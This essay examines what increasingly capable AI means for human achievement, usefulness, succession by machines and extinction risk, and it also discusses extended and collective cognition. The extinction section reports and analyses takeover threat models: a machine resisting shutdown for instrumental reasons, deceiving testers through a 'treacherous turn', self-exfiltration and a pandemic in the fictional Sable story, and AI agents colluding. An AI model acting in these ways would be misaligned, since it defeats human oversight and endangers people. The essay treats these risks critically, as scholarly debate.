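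The value of doing mathematics is more secure. Tao reproduces a page from a difficult 1991 paper by Jean Bourgain, covered with Tao's own annotations from when he was much younger and very frustrated. Working through such papers taught him how Bourgain thought, and he later sought them out. He worries that AI may polish a proof so much that readers can't tell which steps are hard. The mathematician has had three years of the kind of education Tao got from Bourgain's papers, and she knows the theorem in a way she wouldn't if she had looked it up. De Toffoli and Duede point out that someone who can follow a proof doesn't have to take anybody's word for it. She would have this knowledge even if the machine had proved the theorem first.

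Danaher and Nyholm (2020), in *Automation, work and the achievement gap*, name four things that make an achievement greater: the value of what someone produces, how far they caused it themselves, how much effort and time they put in, and how voluntary it was. Suppose a mathematician proves a theorem that a machine could also prove. If she worked without the machine, she caused the whole result, worked hard for it and did so freely. The theorem is also as true and as deep as it would be if no machine could prove it. By these measures, her achievement is intact. It would shrink if she had let the machine do most of the proof, so people's use of machines threatens achievement more than the mere existence of better machines does.

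Danaher and Nyholm begin with Lee Sedol's retirement, but their four measures don't explain his despair. After AlphaGo, he could still have beaten human champions through his own skill and effort. They consider success at Go neither good nor bad for the world, so its value had not fallen either. He had lost the chance to be the best, which isn't one of the four measures.

Their worry does apply to people who have to work with machines. Danaher and Nyholm distinguish workers who direct a machine from those who maintain it and those who carry out its plans. In the Riemann case, Alpöge was mostly a director. A mathematician who filled in details for a machine that had chosen the strategy would have less to be proud of. In *The achievement gap thesis reconsidered*, Scripter objects that Danaher and Nyholm's thesis may mean only that automation takes away some achievements, or that it leaves people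 with fewer opportunities for achievement overall. Automation surely takes away some achievements in proving theorems, but whether it leaves fewer opportunities overall depends on what replaces those achievements. Finding the important ideas in a proof that no human has read could be a considerable achievement.

Being first is the easiest of the three values to lose. If the machine has already published a proof, the mathematician is second, though she may feel what a student feels after solving a textbook problem unaided. If nobody has asked the machine, she tells the world something new, but only because nobody took an hour to get the answer from the machine.

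Mathematicians were seldom indispensable even before AI. Newton and Leibniz invented calculus independently, so the world would still have had it if either had died young. But a second discovery might have taken years, and with AI it takes only an hour. A mathematician who feared a human rival could also move to a problem that nobody else was working on, but this doesn't help against a machine that will work on anything.

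### Being needed

A pessimist can accept that learning and games remain valuable and still argue that they don't replace being useful. Imagine a woman who sorts donated clothes for a charity. She enjoys the work and likes her colleagues. One day she learns that a machine could sort everything in minutes, and that the manager leaves a pile for her out of kindness. The work is as pleasant as before, but she came to be useful and no longer is. On this view, Bostrom's artificial purpose would put everyone in her position, doing tasks left for them that AI could do.

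Hammerton reports that the philosopher Thaddeus Metz's theory of meaning supports this complaint. Metz holds that a meaningful life must be directed toward the good in a way that produces value, and Bostrom admits that fully redundant people couldn't do this. Bostrom asks why loving the good things that already exist isn't enough. It may be enough for a meaningful life, but it wouldn't satisfy the volunteer, who wanted to help. The pessimist is right that nobody can be needed for something that everyone can easily get elsewhere. Likewise, nobody can discover something for people who already have it or could get it just by asking.

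Some needs, however, are for a particular person. A girl whose father reads to her badly doesn't need a better reader, because she wants her father. He is indispensable to her even though he isn't the best at anything, and this is probably the most common way of being needed. Even this kind of need could weaken, since people may come to prefer the company of machines. The Vatican notes that some people have already turned to AI for companionship or deeper bonds, and it insists that AI can only simulate a relationship. Being needed by family is also little comfort to a scientist who had hoped to be useful to strangers.

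But people can be needed only while somebody lacks something. A researcher who hoped a disease would stay uncured until a human could cure it would be putting her own sense of purpose ahead of her patients' lives. The philosopher Carissa Véliz, whom Danaher and Nyholm quote, wrote that AlphaGo's victory did not feel like a win for humanity the way conquering a disease does. If a machine conquered a disease, most people would celebrate, and they would be right to, even if it left some researchers with nothing to do.

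Mathematicians have a better case than doctors for leaving some problems to people, because nobody dies if a proof in pure mathematics is delayed. They could agree not to ask AI about certain conjectures, as chess players agree not to consult a computer during a game. A person who proved one of those conjectures would then be telling the others something they didn't know. But the agreement would be fragile, because any impatient colleague could end it in an hour by asking AI.

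## Whether machines will replace humans or end them

People can survive losing their work, influence and purpose. Some writers expect machines to go further and replace humans as the leading form of intelligent life, while others expect machines to kill everyone. Either prediction could come true without the other, though popular accounts often merge them. Machines might run the world for a million years while humans lived on in a small part of it, as chimpanzees do now. Or a machine might kill everyone with a virus and then stop working because nobody was left to repair the power stations, leaving humans without a successor.

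### Two forecasts from 1978

Robert Jastrow, the director of NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies, wrote in a 1978 Time essay, *Toward an Intelligence Beyond Man's*, that computing power had grown tenfold every eight years since 1946, while raw human intelligence had changed slowly, if at all. He expected computers to begin to match the brain in the 1990s. John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College, hoped that people and computers would then live as partners, with people supplying electricity and spare parts and computers looking after society. Jastrow wrote that the partnership wouldn't last. He predicted that a new species would arise from humans, as humans had from *Homo erectus*, and said that only a "carbon-chemistry chauvinist" would assume it had to be made of flesh.

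The paleontologist Stephen Jay Gould reviewed Jastrow's later book, *The Enchanted Loom*, in The New York Review of Books in 1982. He thought it conceivable that silicon could match human thought, but he rejected Jastrow's claim that the history of life shows steady progress toward intelligence. He argued that insects have done very well without becoming more intelligent, and that the line that led to humans was a series of accidents. Gould added that even if life had always tended toward intelligence, we couldn't use that to predict where industry is going, because computers don't reproduce. He was right about that, but Jastrow's comparison of computers with brains doesn't depend on evolution, and it has held up better than the dates he predicted.

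Hans Moravec (1978), then at Stanford's AI laboratory, gave a stronger reason to expect succession in *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine*. He wrote that even benevolent intelligent machines threaten humans, because they can live in the same ecological niche and would compete for it. They would cost less to make and maintain than people do, and they could work without rest. Their advantage would be greatest in space, where humans need elaborate life support. The Apollo program had put people on the moon for $40 billion, while the Viking program had landed machines on Mars for $1 billion. Moravec argued that if the United States alone stopped developing technology, it would fall to the Soviet army or to richer trading partners, and that if everyone stopped, a virus or an asteroid would eventually wipe out humanity.

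The last step assumes that people can't stop one technology without stopping all of them. People could refuse to build machines smarter than humans and still make vaccines and watch for asteroids. The point about rivals is harder to answer, and it is still the usual reason people give for thinking nobody can stop AI.

### Sutton's four steps

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from the results of its own actions, told the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025 that succession is inevitable. He gave four reasons:

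1. No government or organization can make humanity agree on how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at the human level.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around inevitably gain resources and power.

Patel accepted all four steps, but the first and last are open to doubt. Countries agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer without a world government forcing them to. A ban on superintelligence would be much harder to enforce, since a country that cheated might gain far more than one that secretly made refrigerants. So the first step shows that a halt would be difficult, not that it is impossible.

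The fourth step is true between humans and other animals but often false among humans. The cleverest people in a country seldom govern it, because power also depends on money, allies, popularity and ambition. A superintelligent machine might have as little power as a brilliant adviser who never gets to decide anything, or it might be as dangerous to us as the first humans to reach an island were to its flightless birds. The outcome depends on what the machine pursues and what people let it control, neither of which follows from its intelligence.

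Sutton's forecast is also broad, because the successors might be "augmented humans". Expecting our descendants to have computers in their heads is very different from expecting humans to die out.

### Whether succession would be good

Moravec and Sutton think that machines will succeed humans and that people should be fairly happy about it. The second claim needs its own argument, because someone can predict an event without recommending it, as an astronomer does when predicting an asteroid strike.

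Moravec wrote that the outcome "may not be as bad as it sounds". He argued that machines would take along everything people consider important, including the information in their minds and genes, and could even recreate a human community if the occasion arose. In his view, people already accept that they will die and live on only through their children and culture, so they should be glad if the culture becomes more robust. But preserving information about humans would not preserve humans, just as keeping a dodo's bones in a museum does not preserve the species. Moravec was also certain that machines would keep what people value, but he gave no reason why they would.

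Moravec offered an alternative for people who "don't take kindly to being upstaged". A robot surgeon would simulate a small clump of a patient's neurons on a computer, let the patient check that nothing felt different, and then remove the clump. It would repeat this until the whole mind was running on the computer. Patients could then think a thousand times faster, copy themselves and trade memories. Moravec admitted that in the long run they would mostly remember other people's experiences and that the idea of a separate "you" would become fuzzy. If so, the operation would only delay the end of the individual person.

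Sutton's reasons are more cosmic. He told Patel that the universe had passed from dust and stars to planets, then to life, and was now entering an age of designed beings. He said humans should be proud of starting this age and could choose whether to regard the machines as their offspring. In *The future of AI*, a talk abstract, he says that people should embrace AI "with courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?* reports that he also considers it unethical to treat powerful AI systems as slaves.

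Patel replied that being related to one's successors isn't enough, since Nazis were human too and nobody would happily hand power to a future generation of them. A Russian fed up with the tsar in the 1900s would also have been wise to ask what kind of change was on offer. Patel suggested treating AI as parents treat children, trying to give them good values without planning their whole lives. Sutton answered that most people already have little influence over the world, and that he thinks the present is "pretty bad". He agreed that change should be voluntary and that succession could turn out badly.

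Patel had the stronger argument. Someone with no say in her government can still object to a worse one. Sutton's stages also don't specify whether the designed beings would feel anything. A universe of unconscious machines designing more machines would count as his fourth stage, even though nobody would be there to enjoy it. And if owning a machine would be slavery, that is as good a reason not to build it as to set it free.

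James Lovelock had more mixed feelings about machines succeeding humans than Bratton's account of him suggests. In *Gaia Will Soon Belong to the Cyborgs* (2020), an extract from *Novacene* published in Nautilus, he wrote that people should be "proud as well as sad" about the end of nearly 4 billion years of biological life. By cyborgs he meant electronic beings that would design and build themselves. He thought they might see people roughly as people see plants, and put live humans on display as Kew Gardens displays its collection. He expected no war, because "initially at least" the machines would need living things to keep the planet cool.

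That protection lasts only as long as the need does, and gradual disempowerment has the same weakness. Powell (2019), in *Cyborgs will replace humans and reshape the world, famed scientist says*, explains that machines don't need oxygen, so they might then replace plants with devices that generate electricity, making the air unbreathable. "Eventually, organic Gaia will probably die," Lovelock wrote, and he didn't imagine that the cyborgs would grieve for humans. He predicted that machines would succeed humans first and that extinction would come later, and he accepted both.

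The philosopher and psychiatrist Thomas Fuchs asks why anybody would want machines to replace humans. In *Narcissistic Depressive Technoscience*, published in The New Atlantis, he argues that modern people lost God, felt abandoned, and now look for their own reflection in machines. In his account, they first feel like gods for creating an intelligence. Then they compare themselves with it and feel what Günther Anders called Promethean shame, until some want to step aside. Fuchs recommends that people accept their limits and form real relationships, which is also what therapists recommend to narcissists.

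This may describe some enthusiasts well, but like Freud's explanation of his critics, it concerns motives and leaves the arguments standing. Moravec's point about cheap competitors would be just as strong if he had been perfectly happy with his body. Fuchs does better when he argues that only a living thing, which can die, has anything at stake. If he is right, a world of machines would contain nothing that mattered to anyone in it, which is a serious objection to calling succession good. It isn't an objection to the forecast. Fuchs points out that AlphaGo didn't know it was playing a game, but it won anyway. (His claim that AI can do only narrow tasks was doubtful in 2024 and is plainly out of date now.)

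### How a machine could kill everyone

The best-known argument for extinction comes from Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). John Danaher set it out in steps on his blog, Philosophical Disquisitions (2014). Slightly simplified, they are:

1. The first superintelligent machine could gain such an advantage that it shaped the future of all life from Earth.
2. Almost any level of intelligence is compatible with almost any final goal.
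3. More resources help with almost any final goal, so the machine would probably have reason to acquire them.
4. People's bodies are made of useful matter, and people need many other resources to survive.
5. The machine could therefore have both the power and a reason to do things that would kill everyone.

The second step is called the orthogonality thesis. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) defines intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to a goal. This skill doesn't determine the goal itself, so a brilliant planner might want only to count the grains of sand on an island. People tend to expect great intelligence to come with wisdom and kindness because they have seen these qualities together in humans.

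The third step is the instrumental convergence thesis, which applies even to modest goals. Bostrom gives the example of a machine that has to make just 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can use extra resources to keep recounting them, becoming a little more certain each time. If resources are freely available and it has no other use for them, it never has a reason to stop. By the same reasoning, it has a reason to avoid being switched off, even if it doesn't fear death. Bostrom compares this to people filing tax returns without having any drive to do so.

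Bostrom was careful to say "could" in the conclusion. The orthogonality thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not which ones engineers are likely to produce. He also noted that the reasoning about resources gets more complicated when a machine faces equally powerful rivals.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) for the much stronger conclusion that everyone will die if anyone builds a superintelligence with methods like today's. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) summarizes their reasons. Engineers train a modern AI system rather than write it line by line. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the system performs well, and nobody can tell from those numbers what its goals are. Evolution similarly selected for survival and reproduction, but it produced people who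 crave ice cream. Training a machine to be helpful might likewise leave it with strange goals that happen to look helpful during training.

Yudkowsky and Soares belong to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit. MIRI's *The Problem* explains why such a machine would not have to hate anybody. If its goal were to move a ball up a hill, a person in the way would be an obstacle, just as a wall would be.

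### Replies to the argument

Bostrom argues that engineers cannot rely on testing a machine before they release it, because a sufficiently intelligent machine with a bad goal would behave well during the tests in order to be released. He calls the later change of behavior a treacherous turn. Danaher thinks this argument has a serious problem, since no amount of good behavior could then show that a machine was safe. For all anyone knew, a dangerous one might already exist and be hiding its abilities.

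The problem is smaller if tests of weaker machines are informative. A system that can't plan to deceive can't fake its results, so engineers could apply what they learn from it to a slightly more capable successor. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that methods that work on machines too weak to kill everyone may fail on the first one that can. Kraus objects that they don't explain why they expect such a sharp difference between the two. Engineers might get useful warnings if abilities grow in small steps, but nobody has shown that the steps will be small.

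Kraus also questions the comparison with evolution, because evolution had no engineers who could stop it, look at the results and change the test. He doubts that intelligence alone would win a conflict. Companies could guard their systems better, laboratories could make it harder to order a dangerous virus, and simple AI programs could read everything a more powerful one writes. Billions of other AI agents might also resist a single machine that tried to take over. Yudkowsky and Soares think those agents might cooperate with one another and leave humans out. Whether they did would depend on how well their makers had aligned them.

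The book is vivid largely because of its story about Sable, an AI that steals a copy of itself and starts a pandemic. Kraus finds it implausible that nobody in the story tests Sable properly or suspects an AI of causing the plague. Sable can also solve the Riemann hypothesis. Levent Alpöge and Claude did so in November 2026. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified their proof, and no pandemic or takeover came with it. This suggests that Sable's abilities could arrive separately rather than all at once, which would give people more time to react. It doesn't refute the book's argument, since the story was an illustration and a machine may be much better at number theory than at running a secret laboratory.

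People are already more alarmed than the characters in the story. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports on a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced systems. Moravec's point about competition helps to explain why people who are worried continue developing them even so.

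### Putting a number on it

On September 8, 2026, public warnings from AI researchers prompted many news stories, including *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026). The most quoted estimate came from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%.

Older estimates vary widely. In a 2025 document, MIRI said its research leaders would put the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments soon responded aggressively. The same document quotes Geoffrey Hinton giving a 10% chance that AI wipes out humanity within 20 years and, in April 2024, putting the "existential threat" at more than 50%. Yudkowsky told the journalist Kevin Roose that he had a 99.5% chance of being killed by AI.

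The estimates differ partly because people are answering different questions. An existential catastrophe, as Bostrom defines it, includes disasters that people survive but never recover from, so its probability must be at least as high as that of extinction. MIRI's number assumes that governments do too little. Suppose someone accepts a 90% chance of extinction in that case, but thinks there is only a 12% chance of that case and that the risk is negligible otherwise. Her overall estimate is 0.12 × 0.9, or about 11%, which is close to Hubinger's figure, even though she disagrees with MIRI only about what governments will do.

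In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, Shendruk (2026) complains that such numbers sound scientific but have no data behind them. She is right that they aren't measurements, because there are no past cases of superintelligent machines from which to calculate how often they kill everyone. Hubinger's figure expresses how worried a well-informed person is, and it is a mistake to read it as more precise than that. But missing data are no evidence that the risk is small, just as an engineer's inability to calculate the chance that a new bridge will collapse is no evidence that the bridge is safe.

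### Self-image and survival

Every step in these arguments concerns what machines can do, what they pursue or what people do about it. None depends on people's opinion of themselves, so humans could in principle die out while still believing they were the most intelligent beings in the universe.

Beliefs can still affect survival by changing what people do. Someone who thinks no machine could outwit her may be careless with one. Someone who has learned from Sutton to take pride in her successors may not try very hard to stay in charge. Humility could make people safer or less safe, because one person who accepts that machines are more intelligent may respond by building them cautiously, and another by letting them take over.

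Bratton writes that advanced machine intelligence "does not suggest our extinction". He is right if he means that nobody can infer extinction from the discovery that intelligence isn't unique to humans, but nobody can infer survival from it either. Similarly, knowing that fire is a reaction with oxygen doesn't help a family predict whether their house will burn down, because that depends on the wiring. Bratton also claims that human intelligence exists even more in language than in brains. That may be true, but it wouldn't ensure our survival, since a virus could still kill everyone who speaks a language.

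Bratton also writes that there is no reason to believe the story "would or should end with us". In context, the story is the evolution of intelligence, which could continue after every human had died, as Lovelock expected. Elsewhere in the essay, Bratton mentions that AI could make people so comfortable that they have few children and the population falls to around 2 billion. If birth rates never recovered, the last humans would eventually die of old age, without war or malice. He treats this as perhaps a utopia and perhaps a dystopia, but his theory of intelligence doesn't rule it out.

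A high risk of extinction also would not show that humans matter less. A patient with a 90% chance of dying is worth as much as her doctor, and her prognosis makes it more urgent to treat her. People who fear extinction usually do so because they think human lives matter a great deal.

The extinction argument has no premise that humans are central, superior or special, which is a reason to doubt that the fear is only hurt pride. Some people suspect it is, and Bratton suggests something close to this when he puts those who expect catastrophe under depression, his fourth stage of grief. But Bostrom begins by asking readers to imagine all possible minds, with every human mind in one small cluster. On that scale, he writes, the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill are close neighbors. He also warns against expecting a machine to share human motives. The hopeful assumption that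 any superintelligence would turn out wise and kind depends more on taking humans as the model.

The argument works for other species too. The sailors who reached Mauritius were more powerful than the dodos, had goals unrelated to them, and brought animals that ate their eggs. A dodo could have predicted its species' extinction without being vain. To call that extinction bad, we have to believe that the dodos' lives had some value, but not that dodos were the most valuable or the most intelligent animals on the island.

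Pride could still distort the numbers, since estimates like Hubinger's depend so much on personal judgment. Someone who hates the idea of being outclassed may put the risk too high, while someone who has spent her career building these machines may be tempted to put it too low.

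## Whether human intelligence was ever located in individuals

People who compare humans with machines usually picture a contest between one person and one machine. Bratton objects because he thinks human intelligence exists more in language and other shared structures than in single brains. If he is right, AI has shown that people were wrong to credit individuals with abilities that belonged to many people, living and dead, together with their tools. The case for this view predates chatbots, and most of it doesn't depend on AI.

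### How a ship finds its position

In November 1980, the researcher Edwin Hutchins was aboard a US Navy ship to study its steam plant crew. He spent most of a day on the bridge as the ship came in from the Pacific to Seattle, and the navigation team caught his attention. When he began a proper study in 1984, he meant to find out how individuals think outside the laboratory. He realized only after his first period at sea how much of the thinking was shared.

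*Cognition in the Wild* (Hutchins, 1995) treats a ship's whole navigation team as the thing that thinks. Near land, the team had to work out the ship's position every few minutes. Sailors on each side of the ship sighted landmarks through an instrument that gave the bearing, the compass direction from the ship to the landmark. They reported the bearings over an intercom to a colleague who wrote them in a log. The plotter then drew a line through each landmark on the chart along its bearing, and the ship was where the lines crossed. The plotter could find the ship's position without seeing the landmarks, using bearings from sailors who didn't need to know the position themselves. Surveyors had already done some of the work by measuring where every lighthouse on the chart stood.

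Hutchins concluded that a group's abilities depend on its organization, and that nobody could predict them just from knowing its members. He denied that two heads are always better than one, and his computer simulations suggested that more communication doesn't always help. In a later paper, he wrote that researchers in cognitive science had mistakenly credited whatever is inside a person with abilities that the person has only while working with tools and other people.

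The ship example shows that individuals do less than they seem to, but they still do a good deal. The Navy's division of labor doesn't show that the job is too big for one mind. Hutchins had navigated racing yachts, and on a small boat one sailor can take the bearings and draw the lines. The tools are harder to do without, because even an excellent sailor would struggle to fix a position with no chart or compass. Individuals also did some of the work largely in their own heads, such as recognizing the right lighthouse.

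### Otto's notebook

Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The Extended Mind*, made the bolder claim that a tool can be part of a person's mind. Their first example is the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Players often press a button to turn a shape on the screen and see whether it will fit. Choosing and pressing the button takes about 0.3 seconds, while turning the shape in the imagination takes about a second. They argue that if a process would count as thinking when it happened in the head, it should also count as thinking when part of it happens outside.

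Their best-known example concerns two people who want to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that it is on 53rd Street and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes new information in a notebook he always carries. He looks up the address and goes there too. Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she thought about it, because the information was in her memory. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto also believed it before he looked it up, because his notebook plays the role that memory plays for Inga. They allow that experiences may depend only on what happens inside Otto, and they don't say that the notebook is conscious.

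They list four features that make the notebook part of Otto's mind. He rarely acts without consulting it when its contents matter, and he can easily get the information, trusts it automatically, and wrote it down because he had once accepted it. They are less sure that the fourth is necessary. Another person could play the same role as the notebook. The basketball coach John Wooden rarely remembered names, so his wife, who had an excellent memory for them, recognized people for him.

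In 1998, Clark and Chalmers thought the Internet would usually fail these conditions, except for someone unusually dependent on it and trusting of it. Some people now consult a chatbot as often as Otto consults his notebook. But the chatbot usually tells them things they have never accepted before, so using it is more like asking a well-read stranger than remembering. Careful users also check its answers instead of trusting them automatically, so by these conditions the people who use AI most sensibly have the weakest claim that it is part of their minds.

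### What people learn from one another

In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that humans did so well as a species because they learn from each other, and that individual cleverness matters much less than people suppose. One of his examples is the expedition of Robert Burke and William Wills, who died in 1861 beside a creek in the Australian interior where the Yandruwandha people lived well. The explorers ate nardoo, a local fern, but didn't prepare it as the Yandruwandha did, and it probably made them weaker. They were no less intelligent than the Yandruwandha, but they lacked a recipe that generations of people had worked out and that someone could follow without knowing why each step mattered.

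Evans and colleagues call this process the "cultural ratchet", a term from the psychologist Michael Tomasello. Each generation keeps what the last one learned, so nobody has to work everything out again. Writing and bureaucracy extend the process. Evans and colleagues give the example of a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts without understanding what the accounts did for the economy, and they conclude that the system was more intelligent than he was.

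Language models draw on the same accumulated record because they learn from the arguments, recipes and computer programs of millions of people. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, give the example of a job applicant who asks a chatbot for help with a cover letter. In their view, she is really dealing with thousands of earlier applicants, millions of other letter writers, and the workers whose ratings helped train the model.

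This makes the contest between one person and one machine look unfair. People don't usually feel humiliated to know less than a library, and a chatbot that covers more law than any single lawyer learned it from lawyers. But this argument applies only to what machines learn from people. In 2017, DeepMind introduced a version of AlphaGo that studied no human games. Starting from the rules, it trained by playing against itself and soon beat the version that had beaten Lee Sedol. Go players can't take comfort in the idea that it was only repeating what human teachers knew. Language models also now learn partly by trial and error, so the share of their ability that comes from the human record may shrink.

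### Minds, markets or tools

Writers who agree that much of human intelligence is collective still disagree about what AI systems are. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, the Google researcher who works with Bratton, thinks they are intelligent in the full sense. In *What Is Intelligence?* (2025), he treats intelligence as the ability to predict and influence the future, and argues that larger intelligences form when smaller ones combine, as complex cells formed from simpler cells living together. On this account, a person is a society of cooperating parts, and a model that predicts well is also a kind of intelligence.

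His 2026 paper with Bratton and James Evans applies the idea to groups of people and machines. Evans and colleagues say it is unclear what "human scale" intelligence means, because human intelligence is "already a collective property". They call mixed teams "centaurs", and expect one person to direct many AI agents, one agent to serve many people, and the same person to move between several such teams in a day. Chess players used the word for a human and a computer playing as a team. For some years such a team could beat a computer alone, but chess programs have since become so strong that the human adds very little.

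Farrell and colleagues deny that large models are intelligent agents. They compare a model to a market price, which sums up what thousands of buyers and sellers know about a product so that nobody has to understand how the whole industry works. The price is useful, but nobody thinks it has a mind. They suggest that a chatbot seems to have one because people find it easier to think of large systems as characters, and they call chatbots the successors of Hercules and Peter Rabbit. Shalizi (2025), one of the four, wrote that language models are "not so much minds as a new form of information retrieval".

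Evans was another of the four. His two papers agree that models contain the accumulated work of many people, but the first, by Farrell and colleagues, denies that models are agents, while the second describes billions of interacting minds, human and non-human. The papers also disagree about people. Farrell and colleagues say that markets and libraries work only because individual humans can perceive a changing world, revise their beliefs and invent new goals. On that view, intelligence is located in individuals, who share information with each other.

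Part of the 2025 paper has aged badly. It said that AI systems were very far from such human abilities and that making models larger would not turn them into intelligent agents. "Information retrieval" is a poor description of the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, because nobody had written it down for Claude to retrieve. Farrell and Shalizi still hold their view. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*, published in May 2026, they write that a model creates a relationship between its users and the people who wrote its training text, and hides this by making users think they are dealing only with a machine. That can be true even if the machine is very good at mathematics, just as a clever student may owe most of what she knows to her teachers.

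Pavanini (2024), in *Postphenomenology and Human Constitutive Technicity*, starts from tools instead of culture. He draws on the philosophers Bernard Stiegler and Peter Sloterdijk, who hold that humans never existed without technology, because tools influenced how the species evolved. Pavanini concludes that AI makes people feel diminished only insofar as they think technology played no part in making them what they are. He criticizes other philosophers who accept that tools shape people's experience but still assume something purely human underneath.

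His history is plausible, but "only" is too strong. Lee Sedol knew that boards, stones and centuries of written games had made him a Go player, and losing to AlphaGo still ended his career. A pianist who owes everything to the piano might also be upset to hear a machine play it better. Some people may be comforted that their abilities were never purely their own, but others will still mind losing first place.

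### The pencil that thought

Adams and Aizawa open *Defending the Bounds of Cognition* with a joke: "Why did the pencil think that 2 + 2 = 4?" Clark's answer, according to them, is that the pencil was coupled to the mathematician. They think Clark confuses what helps someone think with what does the thinking. I need a lamp to read at night, but the lamp isn't reading. Similarly, Otto's notebook may help him remember without being part of his memory.

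In his reply, *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind*, Clark suggested that their aim was perhaps "merely to terminally embarrass" him and his allies. The joke misses the original paper's claim, which is that the person and the tool together form a thinking system, not that the tool itself thinks. A single brain cell doesn't believe that 2 + 2 = 4 either, but it is still part of the system that does.

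This answers the joke, but Clark still has to explain why the notebook is like the brain cell and not like the lamp. Piredda (2017), who defends the extended mind, says in *The Mark of the Cognitive and the Coupling-Constitution Fallacy* that one of the two main criticisms of the theory is that its supporters have no criterion for what makes a process cognitive. Adams and Aizawa accept that an extended mind could exist but deny that any does.

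Without a criterion, "intelligence" could become so broad that it applies to everything. A river sorts stones by size along its bed, which no stone could do, but hardly anyone would call the river intelligent. If the word covered every system whose parts jointly achieve something, calling AI intelligent would be true but uninformative. The same doubt applies to the Sumerian grain accounts. They recorded more grain than the scribe could have remembered, but Evans and colleagues need to say what else the accounts did before calling them more intelligent than he was.

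*Cognitive Spread*, by Zed Adams (not Fred, the critic of Clark) and Maher, denies that the main argument for the extended mind confuses helping with thinking. But it holds that thinking spreads across a system only if the system as a whole takes responsibility for what its symbols mean. Hutchins's team seems to satisfy this condition. If three lines on the chart fail to meet near a point, somebody has made a mistake, and the sailors take the bearings again. The river can't make a mistake, because nothing it does is a claim about the stones. The condition is sensible, though it doesn't reserve intelligence for systems that include people. A group of AI agents that checked its own work and corrected its errors might satisfy it too.

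Even if the team does the thinking, people can still compare its members. An employer with one vacancy must choose between two applicants, and knowing that both depend on language and the Internet doesn't help her decide. Under this theory, the comparison is between a person with tools and a machine with tools, but the machine can still perform better.

### The same team without the human

Hutchins's navigators have already faced this kind of competition. A satellite receiver can now give a ship's position continuously, without anybody sighting a lighthouse. Finding the position is still a collective achievement, since it depends on engineers, launch crews and satellite operators, but it no longer depends on sailors taking bearings. A system can remain distributed after some of its members become unnecessary, so someone who hopes that distributed intelligence will keep people necessary has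 to show what the system would lose without them.

Clark and Chalmers say that when a person and an external tool work as one system, removing the tool lowers the system's performance, just as losing part of the brain would. They had notebooks in mind, but one can also remove the person and check whether performance drops.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes two experiments that make this easy to do. In both, people saw an AI system's answer and could accept or overrule it. One task was to spot fake hotel reviews, and the other was to classify pictures of birds.

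| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together | Gain from adding the AI | Gain from adding the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | +14 points | −4 points |
| Pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% | +9 points | +17 points |

Removing the person would reduce the number of correct answers by 17 in every hundred for birds and increase it by four for hotel reviews. But the AI helped the people judging reviews more than it helped the people judging birds, so someone judging reviews who knew only how much her own score had improved might think the partnership was a great success. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that the people who were worse at a task were also worse at deciding when to trust the AI.

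A person's contribution can shrink even if she stays exactly as good as she was. Suppose a doctor reviews 1,000 diagnoses by a machine that gets 600 right. She corrects 30% of its mistakes, which is 120 patients, and wrongly overrules 2% of its correct answers, which is 12. Together they get 708 right. A later machine gets 950 right by itself. The doctor still corrects 30% of the mistakes, but that is now only 15 patients, and 2% of the correct answers is 19. Together they get 946 right, so the patients would do slightly better without her. In general, the person's contribution is

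Gain = m × c − (1 − m) × s

where m is the share of cases the machine gets wrong, c is the share of those that the person corrects, and s is the share of the machine's right answers that she spoils. As m falls, the first term shrinks and the second grows. She could make up for this by getting better at spotting errors, or by leaving the machine alone unless she is very sure.

### What the experiments have found

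The 2024 paper combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, most of which used older kinds of AI than chatbots. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone by 0.23. When the person was better than the AI, the combination did better than the person alone by 0.46, but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. Combinations showed some sign of gains in tasks such as writing, where people and AI can do different parts of the work, though the average gain could have been due to chance.

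Machines have improved a great deal since then, but the average result has not. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, with an almost entirely new set of 420 papers. Combinations of people and AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, and again did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.35. The second figure comes from the small minority of comparisons that also tested the AI by itself. Teams did better when people and machines handled different parts of a task, but the studies did not test the division of work experimentally, so some other difference between them may explain this result.

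In medicine, the results of pairing doctors with AI vary. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors worked through written cases. Those who could consult a language model scored 76% and those who could not scored 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. *From Tool to Teammate* tested a better arrangement in a trial with 70 clinicians. The doctor and the AI each made a diagnosis, and the AI then summarized where they agreed and disagreed. Doctors scored 85% when the AI gave its opinion first and 82% when it gave its opinion second, compared with 75% when they used ordinary resources. The AI alone scored 90%. The gap between the teams and the AI wasn't statistically significant, but the trial gives no evidence that the doctors improved on the AI's accuracy.

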